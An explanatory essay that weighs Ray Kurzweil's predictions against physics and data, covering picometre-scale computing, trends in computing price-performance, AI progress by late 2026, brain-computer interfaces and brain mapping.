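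Kurzweil writes that the theories of physics at these scales describe changes that a computer could calculate, and that many such changes can serve as the basis for a general-purpose computer. But a computer also needs parts that stay where the builder puts them and keep their state until something changes it. Kurzweil's examples of "early-adopter" picotechnology include a microscope that can make out features of 77 picometres and a detector that senses a movement of one picometre. These instruments measure tiny distances but don't have parts that small. Physicists who look for gravitational waves, for example, measure movements much smaller than a proton using mirrors that weigh 40 kilograms.

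In the exchange printed in Kurzweil's book, Drexler said he couldn't see how picometre-scale structure could be made from the stable particles physicists know of without the enormous pressure inside a collapsed star. Even there, he said, the matter would be a solid lump like a metal, but a million times denser. Kurzweil replied that scientists already manipulate subatomic particles in accelerators and on tabletops. Drexler answered that by this standard all technology is picotechnology, because all matter consists of subatomic particles, and that smashing particles together "produces debris, not machines or circuits".

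### Why atoms are the size they are

Drexler's objection follows from the mass of the electron. An electron in a hydrogen atom is attracted to the nucleus, and this energy, e²/(4πε₀r), favours a small radius r. But quantum mechanics makes a confined particle move faster the more tightly something confines it, and the energy of that motion is about ħ²/(2mr²), where m is the electron's mass. The atom settles at the radius that makes the total energy lowest:

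r = 4πε₀ħ² / (me²) ≈ 5.3 × 10^-11 metres, or 53 picometres

Only m, among the particle properties in this formula, might differ in some other kind of matter. A heavier electron would make the atom smaller.

Confining an ordinary electron within a radius of one picometre takes about 38,000 electronvolts. The attraction of a single proton at that distance offsets only about 1,400 electronvolts of that, and a chemical bond has an energy of only a few electronvolts. So no chemical structure could hold electrons that tightly, and the electrons would push it apart.

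Heavy atoms come closest to an exception. A uranium nucleus has 92 protons, which pull the two innermost electrons to within about a picometre of it. These electrons can't store information because they fill all the states available to them, and if something knocks one out, another replaces it in less than 10^-17 seconds. The outer electrons also keep uranium atoms from packing more closely than other atoms.

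Gravity can supply the missing pressure in a white dwarf, the collapsed core of a star like the Sun. At a density of a tonne per cubic centimetre, the electrons are about 1.5 picometres apart and the pressure is several billion times that at the centre of the Earth. Without the star's gravity, a cubic centimetre of this matter on Earth would burst with about the energy of a one-megatonne bomb. Goertzel's route needs a way to keep such matter compressed, and no known material could do so.

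Atoms can also be shrunk without pressure by using muons, particles just like electrons but 207 times heavier. Physicists have made atoms about 200 times smaller than normal by replacing the electron with a muon. But a muon lasts only about two millionths of a second on average. That might be enough for trillions of operations, because processes in such small atoms are fast, but the computer would need a constant supply of new muons. Creating each one takes at least 106 million electronvolts, so maintaining a trillion of them would take about 8 megawatts, even if the equipment wasted no energy. Muons also bring light nuclei close enough to fuse, and heavy nuclei tend to absorb them. In lead, a muon survives for less than a ten-millionth of a second.

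Drexler said that a stable particle like an electron but a hundred times heavier would change the prospects for building machines smaller than atoms. For decades, accelerators have had enough energy to make such a particle, but none has been found.

Nuclei avoid the problem with electrons, because protons and neutrons are about 1,800 times heavier than electrons and a different force holds them together. Some nuclei can even store a bit, such as a form of hafnium that stays in an excited state with a half-life of 31 years. But in ordinary matter each nucleus sits in the middle of an atom, so bits in neighbouring nuclei are still an atom's width apart. De Garis's gain would require continuous nuclear matter, and nuclei can't grow very large. The force that binds protons and neutrons reaches only close neighbours, while every proton repels every other proton. The largest stable nucleus has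 208 protons and neutrons. The heaviest anyone has made has 294 and lasts less than a thousandth of a second. A stable strangelet would escape this limit, but nobody has found one.

Storing bits in the quarks is harder still. A proton in its lowest state can point its spin up or down, so it can store one bit, and quantum computers already use nuclear spins this way. To store more, it would have to enter a higher-energy internal state. The first of these takes nearly 300 million electronvolts to reach and lasts about 6 × 10^-24 seconds, roughly the time light takes to cross the proton. It's also impossible to pull out a quark and wire it to another one, because the force between quarks doesn't fade with distance, and the energy spent separating them makes new quarks, which join up with the old ones.

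De Garis's gain also looks smaller when measured by mass instead of volume. If parts one femtometre apart exchange signals at the speed of light, each has to change in about 3 × 10^-24 seconds. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, each part then needs about 300 million electronvolts of energy. A cubic centimetre of these parts would need the energy in about 550 million tonnes of matter, so the computer would have to weigh at least that much. It would run at, but not above, Lloyd's limit for its mass. De Garis expects artilects to shrink because smaller ones will outcompete larger ones, but with the particles physicists know today, the shrinking would stop at the size of the atom.

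## Whether the growth of computing will continue that far

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in computing, estimates that $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second. Ray Kurzweil expects the same sum to buy 10^42 calculations per second by 2080, based on the law of accelerating returns. That would require roughly ninety more doublings.

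### Five technologies and one curve

Kurzweil set out the argument in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He starts with how a single technology improves, which is slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. A graph of this looks like a stretched letter S. He argues that the slowdown pushes engineers towards a replacement. In his example, engineers made vacuum tubes smaller and smaller until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors were already in use in radios.

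In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought on 49 machines of the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law applies only to the last of these. It is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end before 2020. Because the S-curves of the five technologies join into one rising line on his chart, he inferred that a sixth technology would then take over, which he thought would be three-dimensional circuits made of molecules.

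He also found that the line gets steeper. Price-performance took three years to double around 1900, two years in the middle of the century and about one year by 2005. He attributes this to cheaper computers attracting more investment and to engineers using computers to design the next ones.

Some independent evidence supports the steepening. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examines six long records of data storage, transmission and computing speed, and rejects a constant doubling time for all six. It also questions whether such trends can last. If each doubling took nine-tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first, so the pattern cannot continue indefinitely. The economist William Nordhaus read the early history differently, finding in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) a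 sharp break around the Second World War, when electronic computers appeared.

Five technologies mean only four handovers from one to the next. The French mathematician Laplace devised a rule for small samples, which puts the chance of another success after s successes in n tries at about (s + 1)/(n + 2). Four successes in four tries give an 83 per cent chance that the next handover will succeed and, by the same reasoning, a 50 per cent chance that the next five all will. The five technologies also contributed very unequally to the long trend. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought 1.6 trillion times as much computing in 2023 as in 1959, and nearly all of that gain came from integrated circuits.

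The sixth paradigm Kurzweil predicted hasn't arrived. His favourite candidate was the carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of carbon about a nanometre wide. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, but a leading AI chip now has about 200 billion silicon ones. Chipmakers kept the price of computing falling in other ways, mainly with silicon chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once on shorter numbers. Kurzweil was right that growth would continue after the old kind of progress slowed. But the sixth paradigm was supposed to bring a great deal of room for improvement, and silicon chips have much less left.

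### How fast prices are falling

Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as when his 2005 book came out. That means computing per dollar doubled about every sixteen months, a rate hardly any other industry has matched, but slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2005. If growth had kept accelerating as it did on his chart, the doubling time would now be about nine months.

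The one-year figure may have been too optimistic from the start. Kurzweil compared the IBM computer he used as a student in 1967 with his $2,000 notebook of 2004, which gave about eight million times as much processing per dollar. That is 23 doublings in 37 years, or one every nineteen months. He gave the number as 24, and argued that better memory and software would shorten the doubling time further. On these numbers, computing has grown exponentially at a fairly steady rate for more than half a century, with at most slight acceleration.

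Epoch AI's figures for AI chips show slower growth still. From 2023 to 2025, the performance a dollar bought grew about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. It hardly improved until mid-2024, then rose rapidly as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.07 years for graphics chips used in machine learning. Part of the gap arises because Kurzweil plots the best machine available at each date, while the newer Epoch AI figures average over the chips that people bought.

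Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain, 10^16 calculations per second, by around 2020. At the end of 2025, $1,000, adjusted for inflation since 2005, bought about a quarter of that. The figure is about 3 per cent if one calculation means a step of arithmetic on eight-bit numbers, which is closer to how he counted.

Recent growth in AI computing has come more from higher spending than from better performance per dollar. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of AI chips in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a fivefold rise. Performance per dollar rose about 2.3 times over the same period. Kurzweil counts on growing investment to shorten the doubling time, but spending that grew fivefold every two years would exceed world economic output in about eight years.

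### Working out the schedule

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That would require price-performance to double about every five months. The table starts from 10^17 in 2032 and shows when the later levels would arrive if doubling took longer. The starting date is a little generous, since projecting from today's AI chips with a doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy 10^17 in about 2034.

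| What $1,000 buys (calculations per second) | Kurzweil's date | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Mid-2040s | About 2062 | About 2072 | About 2083 |
| 10^42 | 2080 | About 2115 | About 2143 | About 2173 |

The schedule is also odd because growth would slow down just after intelligence had multiplied a billionfold, with the step from 10^26 to 10^42 allowing eight months for each doubling. The slowdown disappears if the step to 10^26 starts from 10^20, a figure that Kurzweil gives in passing for specialised chips combined with spare computing power on the internet. Both steps then take about eight months per doubling. But computing would have to double every five months to get from the prices of late 2025 to 10^20 by 2032.

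If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every sixteen months, it would reach a little under 10^20 calculations per second in 2045. A trillion dollars' worth of new machines would then have about 900 times the capacity of all human brains, whereas Kurzweil expected a billion times. He could keep his date by arguing that a factor of 900 is enough to transform society, since the billion was a guess. That argument wouldn't work for his prediction of 10^42 calculations per second by 2080, which is only about the amount of computing. The heat that ordinary chips release would also stop them long before they reached that level.

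### Why a ceiling is hard to see coming

The commonest S-curve in forecasting is the logistic curve, which rises towards a ceiling M:

P = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date at which P reaches half the ceiling, and a is the growth rate when P is far below the ceiling. As P rises, the growth rate falls to a(1 − P/M). At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 per cent slower than a true exponential, a difference nobody could detect in noisy data. At 10 per cent, it is 10 per cent slower, and fewer than four doublings are left. A century of smooth growth therefore gives very little information about where the ceiling is.

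Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, supplied some of the data that Kurzweil used for the history of life and technology, but disagreed with Kurzweil's conclusions. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. When he fitted an S-curve to great milestones, from the origin of life to the internet, the present fell near the middle of the curve, where change is fastest and about to slow. An exponential fit put the next great milestone near the end of the 2000s, while the S-curve put it in the 2030s. This difference doesn't settle much, because the choice of milestones is subjective, and the smartphone could be counted as one for the late 2000s.

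His other complaint was that people choose which events count as milestones. Someone who lists the important events of the last ten years, the last hundred, the last thousand and so on will find that the gaps between them shrink towards the present. A scholar in 1700 would have found the same pattern and placed the great acceleration in about 1700. Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists from different sources, but their compilers all lived at about the same time and would share this bias.

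The bias doesn't affect the chart of computers, because performance and price are measured quantities. However, *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, on the website LessWrong, suggests that Kurzweil picked technologies that fit his law and left out those that don't. A commenter on the review pointed to aircraft. The speed record for crewed jets dates from 1976, and airliners fly more slowly today than Concorde did. Rockets were faster, but they never became cheap enough to replace jets.

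Kurzweil would reply that his law covers only information technologies, not aircraft. That restriction is fair, and it matters a great deal for his later epochs. He wrote in 2005 that physical products would become a kind of information in about twenty years, once factories could build with molecules. Until then, by his own definition, the law doesn't cover planets, organs or nanobots.

### The complexity brake

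Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They granted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level software needs a scientific understanding of how people think, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. As researchers look deeper into a natural system, they find more special cases and their theories become more elaborate. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They expected people to still be wondering at the end of this century whether the Singularity was near. AI Impacts also sees the growth of this understanding as a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators.

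Kurzweil replied a week later in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He cited a German study of a standard planning problem, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for one of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to tens of millions of bytes, less than many ordinary programs. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns.

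His point about algorithms has held up very well. His point about the genome is weaker, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Kurzweil had said in 2002 that simple cellular automata can behave in ways nobody can predict without running them.

AI then advanced by a route that neither side had relied on. Engineers trained very large networks on text and images, and the networks learned to write, program and prove theorems, although nobody could explain in detail how the networks or human brains do these things. So the complexity brake didn't hold AI back, and Allen and Greaves's timetable looks far too slow. Kurzweil's dates have held up better than his reasons for them, which included nanobots scanning the brain from inside. The brake may still slow efforts to understand the brain itself.

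### More researchers for every doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured another constraint, the growing number of researchers needed to sustain progress. Moore's law held from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the beginning. The pace stayed steady because the industry kept hiring, with research effort growing by almost 7 per cent a year. The average researcher's contribution to the growth rate halved roughly every ten years.

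Each doubling has therefore taken about 14 per cent more researchers than the last. At that rate, the ninety doublings to 10^42 would require more than 100,000 times as many people working on chips as in 2014, and there aren't enough people. Kurzweil answers that machines will do the research. This has become the most important part of his case, because it would let the number of researchers grow as fast as computing does. Bloom and his colleagues' data can't refute it, because they come from a period when all the researchers were human, but they do show how much help the machines will have to provide.

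### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil (2006) said in a talk that many things are hard to predict, but that if someone asked him for the price of computing in 2010 or of reading a unit of DNA in 2012, his figure was likely to be correct. His record since then has broadly matched this claim. The table lists forecasts from his 1990 and 2005 books and his 2002 talk.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
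| A machine beats the world chess champion | About 1998 | Deep Blue did so in 1997 |
| A supercomputer reaches 10^16 calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Computing moves into three dimensions | 2012 to 2017 | Stacked memory chips went on sale from 2013; molecular circuits have not |
| $1,000 buys the capacity of a brain | About 2020 | Still short at the end of 2025 |
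| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Machines pass short versions; Kurzweil's bet is open |
| Nanobots scan the brain from inside | 2020s | No such nanobot exists |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | About 2027 | No working prototype |
| Virtual reality from inside the nervous system | About 2030 | No working prototype |
| Nanobots and other devices replace the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys and stomach | Early 2030s | Surgeons have begun to transplant pig kidneys, but nanobots replace nothing |

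Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute trials. The test in Kurzweil's bet will be much harder, because the judges will get two hours with each candidate.

Kurzweil rates his predictions as more accurate than outside volunteers do. In 2010 he judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to assess predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they marked about as many of those for 2009 wrong as right, and more than half of those for 2019 outright false. In the table, his predictions about what machines can calculate were at most a few years too early. But none of his predictions about machines that have to work inside the body has come true yet, and some of those are due within a few years.

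### How far AI has come by December 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for a result of that kind was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives this as one example of a general tendency to underestimate AI progress. He himself forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to manage tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 per cent reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

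Forecasters' biggest surprises came in 2026, and their predictions for 2025 were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Forecasters were also close on most of the other tests, though their forecast for a test of computer hacking was 20 points too low.

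AI has also started to speed up its own development. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR also reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

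This is the best evidence so far for the feedback behind Kurzweil's law, in which each generation of a technology helps to build the next, but it is much weaker evidence for his hardware curve. Smaller and cheaper components are no longer the main source of AI's progress, though Scaruffi (2018) credited them as such in *Intelligence is not Artificial*. Between 2023 and 2025 spending on AI chips more than doubled each year on average, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Cheaper chips contributed the least of the three, at 49 per cent a year.

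### From proofs to machines

Mathematics suits AI because a program can check a proof quickly, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and find out which work. METR's estimate also rests largely on tasks with clear answers. Building with matter gives slower and less certain feedback. A probe microscope takes minutes to place one atom, and the result may be wrong for reasons nobody can see. Todd found no large effect of AI on economic output or employment so far, even though the models had improved faster than almost anyone expected.

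A formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work of 1967 made famous shows why the slow parts matter. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster, the whole project runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. To bring the 10^42 level back from the 2140s to 2080, AI would have to make computing improve about 2.3 times as fast, on average, from 2032 on. Suppose that thinking, programming and simulation take up 60 per cent of the time that chip research needs. Even infinitely fast AI would then speed up the whole by a factor of 2.5, which is just enough. If they take up 40 per cent, the limit is 1.7, and the date slips to about 2098 however clever the machines are.

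Medicine has already gone through something like this. Kurzweil reports that the cost of reading a human genome fell by about 99.997 per cent after 2005, faster than the cost of computing. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved for each billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Drug development became less efficient even as biologists got far better at reading genomes, because trials in patients take years and most candidates fail.

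Kurzweil can reply that a better mind needs fewer experiments, and AI's success in predicting how proteins fold partly supports him. But the AI learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had collected over about fifty years, and no such collection exists for the reactions that would build a computer atom by atom.

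## Whether a human mind can be joined to a machine or moved into one

AI could overtake people without merging with them, so Kurzweil's forecast of merger depends on two further claims. The first is that engineers can link a living brain to a computer so closely that one mind uses both. The second is that a mind can run on a machine alone through brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a brain's structure and activity. Paralysed people already use simple brain-computer links, but nobody has emulated a human brain. His forecast eventually needs both claims, because he expects the machine part of a merged mind to outgrow the biological part billions of times over.

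### How electrodes read and stimulate neurons

When a neuron fires, the voltage across its membrane changes by about a tenth of a volt for around a thousandth of a second. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre can pick up a signal roughly a thousand times weaker than this. *How different immersive environments affect intracortical brain computer interfaces* describes a typical set-up, with two arrays of 96 electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement. The equipment measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, filters out slow waves, and counts how often the signal crosses a threshold in each fiftieth of a second.

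To turn these counts into movements of a cursor, researchers ask the user to imagine moving a hand in directions they specify. Some neurons fire more for one direction than another, so a computer can find a weight for each electrode that makes the following sum match the intended movement:

speed to the right = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₁₉₂n₁₉₂

Here n₁ is the latest count from the first electrode and w₁ is its weight. A second set of weights gives the upward speed. Newer systems use neural networks instead of a simple sum, but they also learn from attempts whose goal the researchers know. It is much harder to train a system this way on private thoughts, because researchers have no record of what the person was thinking.

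Electrodes can also send signals into the brain. A small pulse of current makes the neurons near the electrode's tip fire, usually many at once and in an unnatural pattern. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* reports experiments in which three people with spinal injuries adjusted the pulses until the sensations resembled touching objects such as an apple or a key. When they later tried to tell five objects apart by these sensations alone, they were right about 35 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

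### What people with implants can do

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been unable to move his arms or legs since an accident, became the first person with an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, according to Vance's *The Merge*. A surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his brain. The device has 1,024 electrodes, but many of the threads soon slipped out of place. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, only about 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes remained active, as did about 400 of the second patient's. Arbaugh still reached 9.51 bits per second with the interface.

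Researchers usually measure this speed by having the user click on squares in a grid. With N squares,

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

so one correct click a second on a grid of 900 squares gives 9.8. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts able-bodied people with a mouse at 8 to 10. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32, which it credited to software trained on 50,000 hours of brain recordings.

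Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026 and in more than 30 by November. That month, it announced that the American drug regulator had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the regulator has not approved the implant itself. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a second trial, for people who have lost their speech, and a planned one for restoring sight.

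The fullest record of daily use of a brain–computer interface comes from a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls speech and wires that pass out through his skin. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates 12 or 13 times a second which speech sound he is attempting. Language software then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job.

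The system got more than 99 per cent of the words right when he copied sentences from a screen. In his own conversations, he rated 53 per cent of sentences completely correct, fixed another 13 per cent himself, and called 26 per cent mostly correct. The American systems of 2023 were already faster, so the advance since then has been in reliability and independence.

Not every implant works this well. Hahn (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, pooled twenty years of results from 14 earlier participants in the same research programme. On average, only 35.6 per cent of electrodes detected neurons firing, but that share fell by only seven percentage points over periods of up to 7.3 years. Three of the 14 arrays that the researchers could test for decoding movement did not consistently give useful signals. Tu (2026),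 in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, lists wound problems and neurological complications from surgery, and warns that small groups and incomplete follow-up make the long-term risks hard to judge.

Some rivals avoid inserting anything into the brain. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. Synchron passes a mesh tube called the Stentrode through the blood vessels to a large vein above the areas that control movement. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports that in five people the Stentrode could still distinguish rest from attempted movement over a year. The table compares these devices with Kurzweil's proposal.

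| Link | Contact points | Position | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stentrode | 16 | In a large vein | 5 in the trial |
| Arrays in the man with ALS | 256 | In the brain | 1 |
| Neuralink | 1,024 | In the brain | More than 30 |
| Precision's film | Up to 1,024 | On the brain's surface | 70 in its published atlas |
| Kurzweil's nanobots | Billions | In the capillaries | None |

### From a thousand electrodes to billions of nanobots

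Neuralink's device has one electrode for every 84 million of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a billion would take 140 years. Researchers have already used microscopes to record about a million neurons at once in mice, but the mice needed a window in the skull and added genes that make active neurons glow.

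Each added contact point may also bring a smaller gain. Hahn found that the quality of the movement signal rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 100 to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100. If that pattern held, going from a hundred electrodes to a billion nanobots would bring only seven such gains. But the researchers measured this only up to 192 electrodes, and only for movement. Nanobots spread through the whole brain would also reach areas that today's implants don't touch.

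Even if nanobots could be built, the blood-brain barrier would be an obstacle. The cells that line the brain's capillaries fit together so tightly that they keep most large molecules in the blood. Kurzweil suggested several ways round this in 2005. A nanobot less than about 20 nanometres wide might slip between the cells, though he thought one that small could do very little. A larger one could scan the neurons from inside the capillary, push an arm through the wall, or burrow through and seal the hole behind it. Doctors could also open the barrier temporarily, as cancer researchers do to deliver drugs.

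The last method has made the most progress. Since 2015 doctors have used ultrasound and tiny gas bubbles to open the barrier in small parts of patients' brains, and it closes again within about a day. Opening it throughout the brain would be much riskier, because proteins from the blood can inflame brain tissue. Staying in the capillaries avoids this problem, and the Stentrode can already read some brain activity through the wall of a blood vessel. But it sits in a vein several millimetres wide, which is hundreds of times wider than a capillary.

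Several companies nevertheless say they want to merge people with AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced an investment in a laboratory that aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, is one of the laboratory's founders. According to Dataconomy, the laboratory hopes to connect "at scale" with the billions of neurons behind human experience. The announcement promises far more bandwidth by combining biology, devices and AI, but gives no measurements.

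Neuralink is also exploring alternatives to wires. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons grown outside the body that would lie on the brain's surface and grow into it. Light would stimulate them, and a camera or electrodes would read them. This might avoid the damage threads do by pushing tissue aside, but a patent isn't evidence that the method works. Precision's co-founder Benjamin Rapoport thinks the number of electrodes is the wrong target. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) quotes him as saying that the old American goal of recording a million neurons at once treated the whole-brain interface as a hardware problem, when it is more fundamentally a data problem.

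### Whether people think too slowly to need a faster link

Oreskovic reports that Kurzweil regards phones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology think people themselves are the slow part. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimated that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, whatever they are doing.

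An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A random letter would carry nearly five bits, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about one, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Slow fingers can't be the whole explanation, because people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded memorise them at a similar rate, and memorising doesn't depend on finger speed. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion memorises it in about five and a half seconds before putting on the blindfold, which is about 12 bits per second.

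The senses take in about a billion bits per second. The investment firm Social Capital cites the gap between these two figures as a reason to build implants. Zheng and Meister argue instead that if thinking is the bottleneck, almost all the capacity of a faster connection between brain and computer would go unused, and Musk could communicate just as well by telephone as through electrodes.

Results from implants fit their estimate so far. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is only slightly above what people achieve with a mouse, and Arbaugh came close to it with about 150 working electrodes. By the typist's measure, the man with ALS communicates at about 5 bits per second. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 for the company's device, but Paradromics also says this figure came from pre-clinical tests, in which it played sounds to sheep and identified them from activity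 in the hearing areas of the brain. Nobody disputes that a brain takes in sound much faster than 10 bits per second, and the tests didn't measure how fast a sheep can make decisions.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure leaves out the rapid, mostly unconscious control of the body. A person who talks while walking over rough ground, for example, is constantly adjusting dozens of muscles. Their objection is a fair correction to a claim about the whole brain, but it does less to support the case for merging with machines, because few people want to connect to a data centre for this kind of bodily control.

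A more serious reply is that a computer linked directly to a person's thinking wouldn't have to communicate through speech or movement. The two halves of the brain already work together through some 200 million nerve fibres without putting their messages into words. A computer joined in the same way could supply memories and ideas before the person had formed a sentence. The 10-bit limit would then apply to what the merged mind did, but the thinking behind it could be far richer. A chess move, for example, carries only about five bits, but its quality depends heavily on the player's thinking.

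Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes a less ambitious version. She has joined Conduit, a start-up that trains AI to turn brain signals recorded from outside the skull into text. In a scene she imagines for 2027, she looks at a chart for ten seconds, and the AI turns her vague reactions into an instruction to relabel it and describe each line. The instruction is about 120 characters long, so even this imagined telepathy transmits only around 12 bits per second. It would save her typing without making her think faster.

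Zheng and Meister's argument therefore works well against links that carry out a person's commands, the only kind built so far for communication. It doesn't rule out the kind Kurzweil wants, which would have to write ideas into the brain. Researchers don't know how neurons represent an idea. The best they can do is suggest the feel of an apple, which the recipient recognizes about a third of the time. The fibres between the brain's halves, unlike such a link, also grew along with the brain, and both halves learned from infancy to use them.

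### Mapping the brain

Moving a mind into a machine begins with mapping the brain's connections, using a method that destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into thousands of extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

In October 2024 the international FlyWire group published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Correcting the mapping software's mistakes took 33 person-years. A 2025 map of a male fly's brain also covered the nerve cord that drives the legs and wings.

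Nobody has mapped the whole brain of a mouse. In April 2025 a project called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of the area a mouse uses for vision, about a five-hundredth of the brain. That cubic millimetre contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before preserving the tissue, the researchers had recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the wiring with the neurons' activity. They have fully checked only a small share of the connections by hand.

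### What simulations reproduce

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a working model in 2024. They gave each neuron a voltage V that follows a simple rule:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

A neuron's voltage V leaks back towards its resting level V₀ at a rate set by τ, while the input I from other neurons raises or lowers it. A neuron with more connections to another has a stronger effect on it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Tests on living flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons took part.

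This is impressive for a model that uses the same settings for every neuron. But it reproduces the pathways for only a few reflexes, and its neurons don't fire until somebody stimulates them. It doesn't learn, get hungry or go to sleep, because the map shows only where the connections are. The strength of each connection, the effect of hormones and the rules for learning have to come from elsewhere. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of a tiny worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and they still can't reproduce all of the worm's behavior.

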